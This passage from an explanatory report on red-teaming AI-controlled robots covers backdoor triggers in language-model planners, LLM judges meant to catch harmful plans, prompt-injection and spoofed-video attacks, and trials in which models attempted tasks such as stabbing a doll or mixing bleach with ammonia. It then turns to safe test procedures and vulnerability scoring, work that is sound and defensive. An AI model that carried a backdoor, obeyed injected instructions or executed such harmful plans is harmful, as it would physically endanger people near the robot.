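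A tester is unlikely to guess the exact trigger, but may not need to. Each trigger consists of two tokens, the words or word fragments that a model processes. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion pairs, which would take 79 years to try at one per second. However, in a version with ten triggers, words that were not triggers still set off the attack in 2.5% of tests. If that rate held for random words, a tester who added 100 of them to ordinary instructions, one at a time, would have a 92% chance of seeing at least one malicious plan. Al Nahian and colleagues present 2.5% as evidence of stealth, since earlier ways of choosing triggers gave 71.6%, but it may be high enough for a tester to detect the backdoor.

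### A second model as judge

*PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that uses another language model to judge the robot's plan. In the simplest version, the judge sees the whole plan and a description of the room at once. The full method removes irrelevant objects from the description and checks one action at a time. After each action, another model call updates a record of where everything is. The record is meant to reveal harm that builds up slowly. For example, a robot might put medicine in a cardboard box and later throw the box away, though neither action looks dangerous by itself.

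The researchers devised 91 harmful behaviours and inserted them into ordinary household plans. In the hardest cases, at least five harmless steps separated the harmful ones. They measured the judge's precision (the share of its alarms that were correct) and recall (the share of harmful plans it caught).

| Judge | Precision, whole plan | Recall, whole plan | Precision, step by step | Recall, step by step |
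|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.2% | 94.0% | 80.7% | 92.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.3% | 85.5% | 75.4% | 85.6% |
| Grok-3-mini | 92.9% | 95.5% | 68.9% | 94.6% |

With these three judges, checking step by step caught no more attacks overall and raised more false alarms. With Grok-3-mini, about 31 of every 100 alarms were false, compared with 7 when it checked the whole plan at once. The judges flagged harmless actions such as throwing away clean towels. Three other models caught only 51–79% of the harmful plans in a single pass, and checking step by step helped them considerably. These figures suggest that a robot builder would do better to choose a good judge and give it the whole plan.

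False alarms would be a bigger problem in ordinary use, where attacks are rare. Suppose 1 plan in 1,000 is malicious, and a judge catches 95% of malicious plans but flags 5% of harmless ones. About 50 of every 51 alarms would then be false, and people would probably start ignoring them.

The step-by-step method also needs two model calls per action, or 20 for a ten-step plan. It assumes the judge is trustworthy and has an accurate description of the room. The researchers tested it on plans they had assembled themselves, not on plans from their backdoored planners, so the results don't show how much of the MuTRAP attack it would stop. In their demonstration on a real robot, the arm carried out a harmful plan and threw the medicine away.

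### From words to wheels

A model can write a harmful instruction without then giving the robot a harmful command. In *From Prompt to Physical Action*, Xie and Wei-Kocsis (2026) trained backdoors into four language models that controlled a small wheeled robot through ROS 2. In one version, the trigger changed the plain-language instruction that the model wrote before producing a command. When the system then asked for the command, the model usually gave the one the user wanted, and the robot moved correctly. In those cases, a tester who read only the plain-language instruction would have wrongly concluded that the attack had changed the robot's movement.

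In the other version, the backdoor altered the command directly. The robot turned left against its instructions in about 83% of triggered trials, while more than 93% of ordinary instructions still worked. The trigger was an everyday phrase, so a user could have set it off by accident.

Xie and Wei-Kocsis also tried a second model as a judge. It cut the attack's success rate to about 20%, but the delay between instruction and movement rose from under 1 second to 8–9 seconds. A kitchen robot could wait that long before cutting an apple. A mobile robot that kept moving at 0.5 metres per second during the check would travel at least 4 metres.

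### Nearly 130,000 answers and no robot

*REDPHYS* (Lou, Zheng and Zhao, 2026) measured wrong answers on a much larger scale. Its red-teaming platform shows a model an image, for example of traffic or a robot's gripper, and asks a question about it. Combining 832 such questions with 12 attacks and 13 models gave 129,792 answers under attack.

The models were wrong 32.9% of the time even without an attack. The platform's "attack success rate" counts all wrong answers, including mistakes a model would have made anyway, so the increase over 32.9% is more informative.

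| Change to the input | Wrong answers | Increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9% | – |
| Misleading patch on a small part of the image | 33.0% | 0.1 |
| A second picture blended into the first | 44.8% | 11.9 |
| An extra image containing misleading text | 49.4% | 16.5 |
| The most effective subtle change to the pixels | 54.6% | 21.7 |
| Instructions added to the question | 64.8% | 31.9 |

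The patch is the closest of these attacks to something an attacker could stick on an object, and it had almost no effect on average. An attacker would usually need access to the robot's inputs to add instructions to the question or change the whole image.

Larger models were not much harder to mislead. In one family, the 122-billion-parameter model was more accurate without an attack than the 9-billion-parameter model (72.8% versus 68.9%), but their rates of wrong answers after injected instructions were almost the same (64.3% and 63.7%). The highest error rate under any attack, 76.8%, came from a model trained specially in physical reasoning.

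None of the three defences gave general protection. A text-cleaning defence reduced errors caused by injected instructions from 65.6% to 43.9% across nine models. When the misleading text was in an image, the same defence slightly increased errors, from 49.1% to 50.8%. An image filter reduced errors caused by one attack that alters pixels from 48.1% to 42.4%, but did almost nothing against injected instructions.

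A real attacker might succeed more often, because Lou and colleagues prepared each attack once and did not adapt it to the model's answers. The models might also have done better if the researchers had not switched off their explicit reasoning. The study measured only the models' answers and did not move a robot. If a model wrongly answered that a gripper had a firm hold, one robot might drop the part, while another might detect the mistake with a force sensor and stop.

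### Refused, attempted, completed

The benchmark company Robocurve tested AI models on real robot arms in a study called RoboHarm. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*, the researchers asked for five dangerous actions without using an attack: stabbing a baby doll, heating a compressed-air can, putting a screwdriver in a toaster, putting a power bank in water, and mixing containers labelled bleach and ammonia. They gave each model each instruction 20 times.

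| Model | Trials | Attempted | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 100 | 80 | 34 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100 | 97 | 60 |
| MolmoAct2 | 100 | 71 | 6 |

Fable refused all 20 times it was told to stab the doll but attempted every other task. MolmoAct2 completed six trials, but this low number isn't evidence of safety, because the model had completed none of the 100 trials in Robocurve's test of harmless stationery tasks. A model that fails because it lacks skill becomes more dangerous as it improves. Hardware also affected the figures, since 25 of the 300 trials ended when an arm overheated.

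In a follow-up called RoboSpoof, Robocurve altered the video shown to five models. ASCII.jp's *人形をリンゴに見せると、AIロボットは刃物で刺そうとする？* (2026) reports that the models attempted the dangerous task in 81 of 300 trials with normal video, 263 with blurred video, and 291 when the scene looked harmless, for example with an apple in place of the doll. The refusals therefore depended heavily on a clear view of the real scene. An attacker would need to control both the video and the instruction, although a dirty lens might also blur the video.

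### What to record at each layer

To find out where an attack succeeded or failed, a tester can keep separate records of the instruction, plan, command and movement, all timed by the same clock.

| Layer | What to record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The user's words, the text that reached the model, and the camera images | Whether a sign, a speech-recognition error or an intruder changed the request |
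| Plan | Every step, any refusal, the exact version of the model and its added parameters, and the judge's verdict and delay | Whether the model misread the request or has a backdoor, and whether the judge noticed |
| Command | Each message sent to the controller, and whether the controller accepted, changed or rejected it | Whether a harmful step became an order to the motors |
| Movement | Position, speed and force, the object in the gripper, any safety function that acted, and video from outside the robot | Whether the order had a harmful physical effect |

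A VLA doesn't output a plan, so the tester has to compare the images and instruction it receives directly with the movements it outputs. As with any other attack, the report should also state what access the attacker needed.

### A slow knife

Models are easy to mislead, which is a good reason to put protections outside them. Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* argues for safety layers that don't depend on the AI being right, such as zones around people. A speed limit in a separate safety controller works the same way whether a backdoor, a printed sign or an ordinary mistake caused the movement, and testers can check it without understanding the model. If the milling arm works behind a fence with nobody inside, a model's errors may ruin castings but are unlikely to injure anyone.

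A kitchen robot can injure someone without breaking any of these limits. Suppose that it may press with at most 50 newtons, about the weight of a 5-kilogram bag. What that force does to a hand depends on the contact area:

pressure = force / area

A flat gripper surface of 10 square centimetres pressing with a force of 50 newtons would exert a pressure of 50 kilopascals. A knife edge 20 millimetres long and 0.02 millimetres wide has a contact area of 0.4 square millimetres, so the same force gives 125 megapascals, 2,500 times as much. The knife can cut a finger while moving slowly, staying over the cutting board and remaining below the force limit. Lowering the limit until the knife is harmless would probably leave the robot unable to cut an apple.

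Limits on speed, force and area control the robot's movement, but the danger can also come from what the robot is holding or what its actions set off. A robot can stay within those limits while mixing bleach with ammonia or throwing away somebody's medicine. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) describes a related problem, "safety-compliant mission hijacking", in which an attacker misdirects a robot that still obeys its safety rules. It also notes that false but plausible warnings can keep a robot stopped, which no speed limit would prevent.

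More specific limits would help. A safety controller could stop the arm whenever it holds a knife within 30 centimetres of a hand, but it would need its own way of recognising knives and hands. If it used the same camera as the model, altered video could fool both. It would be simpler to do the cutting inside an enclosure that hands can't enter, and to keep bleach out of the robot's reach.

Making the model itself more cautious can also make the robot less helpful. In *On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force*, Xie, Rice and Correll (2025) found that safeguards on forceful movement reduced helpful as well as harmful contact with people's bodies. Such safeguards could limit a care robot, which has to touch its patients to be useful.

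Testers can check whether a robot's independent limits are enough by leaving them all switched on, giving the robot a blunt dummy knife and sending it the harmful plan. If the dummy knife reaches a fake hand and no safety function stops it, the limits would not have protected a person from a real knife.

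## How can an exercise be run without injuring anyone?

Testers can accidentally move a robot. *Penetration Testing of Industrial Control Systems* (Duggan, 2005), a report from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, describes a ping sweep of a network that controlled robotic arms 9 feet (2.7 metres) long. A ping sweep is a routine scan that sends a short message to every address on a network to see which devices answer. During the sweep, one arm, whose controller had been in standby, became active and swung around 180 degrees. A person was in the room but happened to be out of reach.

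Duggan describes two more accidents. At a chip factory, a ping sweep meant only to list the devices on the network froze a production system and destroyed $50,000 worth of wafers. A gas utility hired a consultancy to test its office network, and the testers strayed into a section that connected directly to the pipeline controls. The controls locked up, and the utility couldn't send gas through its pipelines for four hours.

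Duggan doesn't explain why the arm moved, but gives general reasons why such equipment can malfunction during tests. The processors are often generations old, a scan can overwhelm the slow network, and the network software may contain bugs that never show in normal use but can make a controller fail when a scanner sends it an unfamiliar message.

The accounts of the three accidents give no dates, places or manufacturers. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) repeats the accounts, but it cites the Sandia report, so it isn't a second source. Better evidence that network traffic alone can disrupt a machine comes from a 2006 incident at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant, which NIST also lists. Unresponsive controllers caused two water pumps to fail, and the operator had to shut down a reactor by hand. In later tests, the same controllers crashed when they received too much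 network traffic. A team should therefore assume that even an ordinary scan could move a robot.

### What current guidance allows

NIST's guide to computer systems that control physical equipment advises testers to use a replica or a simulation where they can, but it doesn't forbid penetration tests on real machines. If testers have to use production equipment, the plant may need to take it offline first, preferably during a planned shutdown. Testers working on a neighbouring office network should take extra care not to stray into the control network, which is the mistake the gas utility's consultants made. NIST also wants the assessment team to include operators, and testers who understand the plant's specific health and safety risks.

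A planned shutdown protects production, but it isn't enough to prevent injuries, because a robot that is out of production may still have power. The arm in the Sandia report was in standby when it swung.

NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (January 2026) began a revision of the guide. Among other changes, it proposes adding guidance on digital twins, which are simulations built to match a particular machine and its surroundings.

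Duggan suggests ways to collect most of the same information without sending anything to a working machine.

| What the testers want to know | Usual method in an office | Safer method on a control network |
|---|---|---|
| Which devices are on the network | Send a message to every address | Read the tables stored in switches and routers, follow the cables, or listen to existing traffic |
| Which services a device offers | Try its ports from outside | List the open ports on the device itself, or scan a duplicate |
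| Which known flaws it has | Run an automated scanner | Read the software version and look it up, or scan a duplicate |

These methods take longer and can miss devices or flaws. A device that rarely sends messages may not show up while the testers are listening, and looking up a version number finds only published flaws. The testers can look for new flaws on the duplicate, where a crash does no harm.

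CPNI's *Cyber Security Assessments of Industrial Control Systems* (2011), from the British government's infrastructure-protection centre, is stricter about equipment in use. It says testers should never develop an attack on an active system, and should mostly just observe production systems. It also rules out fuzzing on production systems, because a fuzzer is meant to cause crashes.

### Writing the rules of engagement

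The rules of engagement should start with the goal, because it determines how far the testers need to go. If they want to know whether an intruder can make the milling arm exceed 250 millimetres per second in manual mode, they can stop at 300 instead of going on to 2,000. Duggan's first question is why the system needs a penetration test at all. If a wiring diagram already shows that the speed limit exists only in the compromised computer, the plant might do better to spend the money on a separate safety controller.

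Next, the testers need consent, often from several owners. The plant may own the arm, while another company owns the maintenance router, a leasing firm owns the milling machine and the robot's maker runs the cloud service. Each can give permission only for its own equipment, so the plant's consent doesn't cover an attack on the maker's servers.

The rules should then list the machines by serial number and network address, along with anything the testers must leave alone. A list alone might not have kept the consultants out of the gas utility's controls. Unplugging the cable between the two networks would have kept them out, and a firewall that blocked their computers from every address not on the list might have too.

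Permitted actions and forbidden effects need to be listed separately, because a permitted action can have an unexpected effect. A ping sweep would probably have been permitted for the 9-foot arms. A rule that no arm may have motor power while someone is within reach would have protected the person in the room, regardless of how the scan affected the arms.

Stop conditions should describe things that anyone can see or hear, so that nobody has to judge whether a problem is serious. They might include an unplanned movement, a person approaching the barrier, lost contact with the observer, or a reply from a device that isn't on the list. Anyone present should be able to stop the test, and the team should restart it only once they know what happened.

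CPNI's guide recommends a schedule of people on call to help the testers and authorise each test. Duggan adds that if the machine can be operated manually, someone who knows how to do it must be there during the test. A robot test also needs a first-aider and a technician who can free a trapped person. Their phone numbers should be on paper, and the phones shouldn't depend on the network the testers are attacking.

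Finally, the rules need to cover restoration. CPNI's guide warns that tests can leave invalid data in a backup system, so the owner has to restore the system before putting it back into service. The plant also shouldn't change the system during the test without telling the testers, so that everyone knows who changed any setting that differs at the end.

Restoring a robot's software after a test can also be dangerous. NIST lists an incident at NASA in which someone installed a security patch on a device controlling a large engineering oven. The patch and the accompanying restart stopped the oven, which led to a fire that destroyed spacecraft hardware. The restart also interfered with the alarm, so nobody discovered the fire for three and a half hours. A team that reloads a robot's software should therefore keep people at a distance until it has checked how the robot behaves.

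#### How much should people know in advance?

On a robot, keeping a red-team exercise secret conflicts with keeping it safe. These exercises test whether an organisation notices an attack, so CPNI's guide says most staff don't get advance notice. But Duggan says the operators of a control system must know about any test and be ready to deal with problems immediately.

The plant can keep the test secret from the staff who monitor the network, as long as they can't start the robot or send someone to inspect it. The supervisor, the operators and everyone else who might go near the robot should know when the test takes place and how to stop it. One informed person should sit with the monitoring staff and end the exercise if they are about to do something risky. The test can then show whether the monitoring staff detect the intrusion. It can't show how an unsuspecting operator would react to a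 strange movement, which no plant should try to find out with a live robot.

#### How detailed should the plan be?

CPNI's guide says the test plan should loosely describe what to test but never how to test it, because a real attacker won't follow the plan. But it also says that testers on a production system need permission for every step. Both rules make sense if they apply at different times. Testers can improvise against a simulation or a controller with no motors attached. Once the motors have power, they should follow a written sequence that the plant has approved.

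Every exclusion also leaves something untested. If testers must start from a computer behind a strict firewall, they may miss a flaw that an attacker could reach another way. CPNI's guide points out that excluded equipment may stay in use for years, so testers should list it next to their results. *Risk Based Scoping of Adversary Centric Security Testing*, from Lancaster University, proposes a framework for deciding the scope of such tests according to risk, and evaluates it on a testbed and in interviews with people who take part in tests of industrial systems.

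NIST recommends independent testers but doesn't require them, even for the most critical systems, because few people have the right expertise. In-house testers know where the dangerous machines are, but they may share the assumptions of the people who installed them. Pairing an outside tester with a plant technician would be a sensible compromise.

### From documents to a moving robot

A team can limit the danger by working through five stages in order and stopping once it has the answer it needs.

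| Stage | What it can show | What the team must show before starting |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Documents | Which connections and settings could affect the motors | All the owners have agreed in writing |
| 2. Simulation | Which commands or settings would cause a dangerous movement | The simulator has no connection to a real robot |
| 3. Real controller, motors disconnected | Whether the controller accepts the attack, and what it would send to the motors | A technician has unplugged the motors and measured that no power reaches them |
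| 4. Restrained robot at low energy | Whether the robot moves as predicted, and whether its protections act | The team has predicted the movement, the restraint can withstand the motors' full force, the power cut-off works, and the team has practised restoring the software |
| 5. Full operation | Effects that depend on full speed, a real load or the normal surroundings | Stage 4 went as predicted, a specific question remains that no earlier stage can answer, and the owners have agreed again |

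In stage 2, the computer that runs the simulation should have no route to a live robot, a condition that is easy to overlook. Many robot programs can control either a simulated robot or a real one, and the only difference may be a network address in a settings file. A tester who believes a command is going to a simulation could start a real machine in the next room.

The replica can be smaller than a whole factory. Zimmerman describes a NIST testbed in which two robotic arms pass parts through a series of simulated machining steps. NIST built it to measure how security defences affect production, but a similar setup could be used to test attacks. CPNI's guide notes that a laboratory system never fully matches the real one. It doesn't carry the normal production load, it may lack some of the real system's connections, and it can't show how operators would react.

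In stage 3, a controller with no motors attached may report an error and not run, because it receives no signals from the encoders. A hardware-in-the-loop test solves this by connecting the real controller to a simulation of the motors and sensors. The simulation calculates how the joints would move in response to the controller's commands and sends back the resulting angles. The testers can then command a speed that would be dangerous on a real arm and see whether the controller allows it.

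At this stage, the team can answer most questions about whether an attack works. It needs a moving robot to find out whether the brakes hold, whether worn gears change the movement and whether a wired safety function cuts the power in time.

#### Keeping the energy low

The energy of a moving object depends on its mass m and the square of its speed v:

energy = ½ × m × v²

Slowing a robot arm from 2 metres per second to 0.2 metres per second cuts its kinetic energy to one hundredth. The limit has to come from hardware, because the purpose of the test is to change settings such as the controller's speed limit. The team can remove the load, bolt solid blocks in the way of a joint or fit a power supply that can't deliver enough current for a fast movement.

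Restraints have to withstand the most force the robot's motors can produce, not just the force the program is supposed to use. A mobile robot can run with its wheels off the floor, a humanoid can hang in a harness and a drone can fly in a netted cage. People should keep their distance even from a restrained robot, because a strap can snap and a robot can shake itself off a stand.

#### When to stop

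If the robot does something the team didn't predict, the team should go back a stage, even if the movement was harmless. A wrong prediction means the team doesn't understand the machine well enough to choose the right precautions. For the same reason, the ABB team never started its robot with the settings meant to destroy it.

Most exercises can end at stage 3 or 4. Answering a question about the speed limit, for example, rarely requires running the arm at full speed with a casting in its gripper. Answering one about stopping distance might, because an arm carrying a heavy load takes longer to stop and the load can slip out of the gripper. Even then, the team could measure the stopping distance in normal operation, without an attack, and combine the result with what it learned from the disconnected controller.

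Sandia National Laboratories' *Guide for Cyber Assessment of Industrial Control Systems Field Devices*, written for military equipment, follows a similar order: background research, laboratory tests of the device on its own, and a final report. The researchers list possible damage and safety problems before anyone tests the device in service. They let experienced testers combine or skip steps. That is reasonable for a controller on a bench, but a team shouldn't skip the checks that come before a robot's motors have power.

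### How far away is far enough?

Testers can't rely on a robot's software limits when deciding where people stand during an attack, because the attack may remove those limits. If a mobile robot has a software speed limit of 1 metre per second but its motors can reach 3, the testers have to plan for 3 metres per second.

In the stopping-distance formula from the warehouse example, v × t + v² / (2 × a), a speed of 3 metres per second, a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking of 3 metres per second squared give:

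d = 3 × 0.5 + 3² / (2 × 3) = 1.5 + 1.5 = 3 metres

That is the bare minimum, before any margin. The result is very sensitive to the assumptions.

| Assumption | Speed | Delay | Braking | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The software limit holds | 1 m/s | 0.5 s | 3 m/s² | 0.67 m |
| The attack removes the limit | 3 m/s | 0.5 s | 3 m/s² | 3.0 m |
| The observer also reacts a second later | 3 m/s | 1.5 s | 3 m/s² | 6.0 m |
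| The limit is gone and the robot coasts when it loses power | 3 m/s | 0.5 s | 0.5 m/s² | 10.5 m |

Someone who trusted the software limit and stood 1 metre away could be hit in any of the other three cases. As the last case shows, cutting the power doesn't apply the brakes on every robot. The team should measure the braking rate by cutting the power during a normal run, on the actual floor and with the actual load. It should base the speed on what the motors, battery and any slope allow, not on a setting.

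The delay includes the time the observer takes to notice a problem and press the button, and the time the equipment takes to respond. Half a second is optimistic for a person who has been watching an uneventful test for an hour. A light beam that cuts the power when the robot crosses it would react faster and more reliably.

The 3 metres are measured from the robot's position when a person or system decides to stop it. The team can mark a line on the floor and cut the power whenever the robot crosses it. People then have to stay at least 3 metres beyond the line, plus a margin for the robot's length, a load that slides off and measurement errors. A solid barrier is better, provided it can withstand the impact. A 200-kilogram robot moving at 3 metres per second has 900 joules of kinetic energy, about the same as a 90-kilogram weight that has fallen 1 metre.

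#### Around a fixed arm

An arm bolted to the floor can't travel, so the main distance to measure is how far it can mechanically reach in any direction. The work area set in its program isn't a safe guide, because an intruder could change it. Suppose the milling arm can reach 1.8 metres, its gripper adds 0.3 metres and a casting sticks out another 0.2 metres. Everything within 2.3 metres of the base is in danger, including the space behind the arm where it never goes in normal work. A barrier placed according to the arm's reach would have protected the person in Duggan's account, who was safe only because of where they happened to be standing.

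The arm can also throw things. If it turns at 125 degrees per second, the end of a 2.3-metre arm moves at about 5 metres per second. An object released at speed u from height h can travel at most this far through the air, where g is the acceleration due to gravity:

range = (u / g) × √(u² + 2 × g × h)

A casting released at 5 metres per second from a height of 2 metres can travel about 4.1 metres horizontally before it lands. With the arm's 2.3-metre reach, it could land about 6.4 metres from the base and then bounce or slide. An attack that turned several joints together could throw it faster and further.

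A fence that keeps people out of an arm's reach may not stop a casting that flies out of the gripper. The simplest solution is to remove the casting, the gripper and anything else that could come loose. If the team needs a load, it should bolt on a weight and put a solid screen between the arm and the people.

### A power cut-off outside the tested system

The robot's own emergency stop is part of what the team is testing, and it may depend on software. The team therefore shouldn't rely on it for safety and should install a separate way to cut the power.

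On a factory arm, the power cutoff can be a switch in the supply cable, ahead of the controller's cabinet. The wires to its button shouldn't pass through the cabinet or any computer on the network. One person should stand at the button, outside the danger area, with no other task.

A mobile robot carries its own battery, so the emergency stop switch has to sit between the battery and the motors. A cable can connect the switch to the stop button over short distances, but over longer ones the team needs a separate radio link that cuts the power when the signal disappears. If the link cut the power only when it received a signal, a dead battery in the transmitter would leave the team unable to stop the robot.

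NIST lists physical switches like these among the non-digital controls that can limit the damage from an attack, because they still work when the computers fail. It also warns that such controls may depend on how fast people react, which is another reason to use realistic delays in the distance calculation.

Before every session, the team should press the emergency stop button during a slow, normal movement and measure how long the robot takes to stop. After the power is cut, energy stored in the motor electronics can keep a motor turning briefly, and worn brakes may let an arm sag. Cutting the power can also leave a person pinned under an arm when its brakes close, so someone on site has to know how to release the brakes by hand while supporting the arm's weight.

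Restoring the power can also be dangerous. A controller that still has the attacker's settings may move the arm as soon as it starts, and false calibration values may take effect at that moment. The person at the switch should lock it off until a technician has loaded clean software or disconnected the motors.

The harness or netted cage from stage 4 also makes it safe to cut the power to a humanoid or a small drone. The piloted helicopter test relied on the crew's manual override instead. A team without an independent way to make its robot safe should stay at stage 3, with the motors disconnected.

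### Robots that share a cloud service

A fence and a switch protect people near the robot on the test site, but they don't protect the owner of another robot that uses the same cloud service.

In 2026, a researcher who uses the name tokay0 took apart a Shark robot vacuum. The vacuum contained a digital certificate that identified it to Amazon's cloud, according to Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026). The certificate should have given access only to that vacuum's messages, but it let its holder send and receive messages for any Shark device in the same Amazon region (a group of data centres in one part of the world).

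According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), the researcher bought two robot vacuums and used the first one's certificate to take remote control of the second. On models with the right hardware, he could also get the live camera feed, the stored map of the home and the Wi-Fi password. This was a careful way to prove the flaw because he owned both robots, could see what the second one did and had nobody else in its way.

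He also watched one region for 24 hours to estimate how many devices the flaw affected. He saw more than 1.5 million serial numbers, about 674,000 of them linked to the kind of reply associated with the command function. Those vacuums belonged to other people, who hadn't agreed to take part. The figure doesn't mean he controlled 674,000 vacuums, or that all of them would have carried out his commands.

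Accounts differ on how the researcher watched the vacuums. CyberInsider's *Millions of Shark robot vacuums vulnerable to remote code execution* describes him monitoring traffic, but Rogerson (2026), in *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum*, writes that the devices were "responding to a command probe". If he sent the probe, he interacted with machines in hundreds of thousands of homes, whereas only listening would have collected information without affecting them. Rules of engagement should therefore state separately whether testers may listen to traffic and whether they may send commands. The law may also treat the two differently, as the next section explains.

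The count can be defended because evidence of scale can persuade a slow company to act. Tom's Hardware's *Shark robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* reports that the researcher told SharkNinja, the manufacturer, about the flaw on 1 March, and that it was still open when he published his method in July. But he could have shown that the flaw was serious with the two vacuums alone, and SharkNinja could have counted its own devices. A team that has the company's cooperation does not need to watch the company's customers.

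The researcher recorded the flaw as patched on 20 July. SharkNinja told Vacuum Wars that it had "completely addressed" the problem (*Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher*, 2026). The fix was entirely in the cloud, so the flaw was in a service that only the manufacturer could repair or authorize others to test. Buying a vacuum gives a tester the right to experiment on it, but not on that service.

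#### Reaching strangers by accident

A tester can also accidentally get into other people's robots. IAPP's *What an accidental hack of robot vacuums can teach us* describes an owner who built an app to steer his own DJI vacuum with a video-game controller. DJI's servers accepted his login token for many other vacuums, and he received data from roughly 7,000 of them in more than 20 countries. DJI fixed the flaw after learning about it.

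A lawnmower that starts unexpectedly could badly hurt someone, whereas a vacuum probably wouldn't. Researchers who examined a robot lawnmower in 2026 could see 267 mowers through a shared server. If they had mistyped a serial number in a test command, they might have started a mower in a stranger's garden.

A safer cloud test uses two robots of the same model, each registered to a different account, in the same fenced area. The testers try to send a harmless command, such as a sound or a flashing light, from one account to the other account's robot. If the command arrives, the service doesn't properly check who owns each robot, and the testers don't need to repeat the test on anyone else's. Their software should contain the two robots' serial numbers and block contact with any other robot. It should also request only those two robots' messages, rather than request all messages and filter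 them later. If a message from another device arrives anyway, the team disconnects, deletes any personal data and informs the manufacturer.

Ideally, the manufacturer sets up a separate copy of the service with only test robots on it. The team could then try attacks that might overload the servers. On the shared service, an overload might leave customers across the region unable to stop their robots from their phones.

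### A worked scope for a factory arm

The following scope applies these precautions to the milling arm. The plant and its measurements are invented.

| Item | What the plant and the testers agree |
|---|---|
| Question | Can someone who controls an office computer make the arm exceed 250 millimetres per second in manual mode? |
| Proof | An instrument with no connection to the controller measures 300 millimetres per second at the tip of the arm. The testers don't try to go faster. If a safety function stops the arm first, they record that as the result. |
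| Consent | The plant signs for the arm and its network, and the leasing firm for the milling machine. The robot maker's cloud service and the maintenance company's router are out of scope, and a technician unplugs both connections. |
| Machines | One office computer, a copy of the firewall between the office and the machines, and the arm with its cabinet, on a network of their own. No cable or radio link leads to the rest of the plant. |
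| Permitted actions | Any attack on the simulation, or on the controller while the motors are disconnected. Once the motors have power, only the approved written sequence, one step at a time. |
| Forbidden effects | Motor power while anyone is inside the fence; movement in automatic mode; a change to safety settings while the motors have power; contact with the milling machine. |
| Stages | Two weeks with documents and a simulation, one week with the motors disconnected, and one day with the bare arm. Full operation is out of scope because a casting wouldn't change the answer. |
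| Restraint and distance | Steel blocks limit how far the base joint can turn. The team removes the gripper and all loose parts, which leaves a reach of 1.8 metres. Everyone stays outside the fence, 2.5 metres from the base at its nearest point, including the person holding the pendant. |
| Power cut-off | A switch in the supply cable ahead of the cabinet, with one person at its button. The team tests it before each session and checks that the brakes hold the arm. |
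| Stop conditions | A movement outside the written sequence; a speed above 350 millimetres per second; anyone approaching the gate; lost voice contact; a message from an unlisted device; anyone calling "stop". The test resumes only when the team knows the cause and the plant manager agrees. |
| People on site | The test leader, the person at the cut-off, the pendant operator, a technician who can release the brakes by hand, and a first-aider. Everyone has the emergency numbers on paper and a phone that doesn't use the plant's network. |
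| Restoration | A technician reloads the software from a copy made before the test and compares every settings file with it, not just the checksum. The technician then refits the gripper, removes the blocks, and checks the emergency stop, gate, enabling switch and speed limit. The arm moves one casting slowly with nobody inside the fence before the plant manager returns it to production. |
| Not tested | Whether the plant's staff would notice the attack, and whether an intruder could get in through the maintenance router or the cloud service. |

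## How are findings rated, reported and repaired?

A red team usually finds more flaws than an owner can repair at once. Most organisations decide which to repair first using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates each flaw from 0 to 10. CVSS was first released in 2005 for ordinary software, and its basic questions don't cover movement or injury.

### How a robot takeover scored 7.3

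The UniPwn attack on Unitree's robots used CVE-2025-35027, a flaw that made a robot run commands hidden in a Wi-Fi name or password. NIST's record of the flaw is based on a disclosure by Austin Hackers Anonymous (AHA!), a group authorized to issue CVE numbers. AHA! estimated the flaw's severity score at 7.3, in the "high" band (7.0 to 8.9).

AHA! used version 3.1 of CVSS, in which an analyst answers eight questions. Seven of the answers have a numerical value here.

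| Question | Answer for this flaw | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Where must the attacker be? | Nearby, within radio range | 0.62 |
| How complicated is the attack? | Simple | 0.77 |
| What account does the attacker need? | An ordinary one | 0.62 |
| Does a user have to do anything? | No | 0.85 |
| How much private data can the attacker read? | All or most of it | 0.56 |
| How much can the attacker alter? | All or most of it | 0.56 |
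| Can the attacker stop the system from working? | No | 0 |

The eighth question is whether the flaw gives the attacker power over anything outside the vulnerable system. AHA! answered no, which selects this version of the formula:

ease of attack = 8.22 × 0.62 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 ≈ 2.07

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0)] ≈ 5.18

score = 2.07 + 5.18 = 7.25, which rounds up to 7.3

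Two of the answers are doubtful. The first is that the attacker needs an account, which AHA! itself calls "somewhat misleading" because a related flaw made the login trivial to bypass. If the attacker needs no account, the score for the same flaw in the same robot rises to 8.1. The second concerns whether the attack can stop the robot from working. Someone with root access can do that, since the published proof of the attack was a reboot. Changing this answer too raises the score to 8.8.

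The attack also depended on several flaws, and CVSS rates each one separately. BeyondMachines lists four, with scores of 8.2, 7.3, 5.0 and 4.7. An owner who repaired only flaws rated 7 or higher would leave the two login flaws unrepaired, even though AHA! notes that a proper fix for the one rated 5.0 would block this route of entry.

Even a corrected score would not account for the physical harm a robot can do. AHA! warns in its disclosure that hijacked robots could endanger the lives of operators and bystanders. But a flaw that gave the same access to an office printer would get the same answers to the scoring questions, and so the same 7.3.

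### Putting injury into the score

*Towards an open standard for assessing the severity of robot security vulnerabilities* (Mayoral Vilches, Gil-Uriarte and colleagues, 2018) proposes a Robot Vulnerability Scoring System (RVSS). The researchers, from Alias Robotics and IOActive, kept the structure of CVSS 3 and added a rating for physical harm to people or the surroundings. They also wanted the score to distinguish a robot's internal network from its external one and to reflect how long ago someone first reported the flaw.

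The complaint about physical access is persuasive. CVSS 3 gives an attack over the internet a value of 0.85 and one that requires touching the machine only 0.2, on the assumption that computers stand in locked, monitored rooms, which isn't true of a robot in a hospital corridor. The age of a flaw is harder to use because it can raise or lower the risk. More attackers know about an old flaw, but more owners may have installed the fix.

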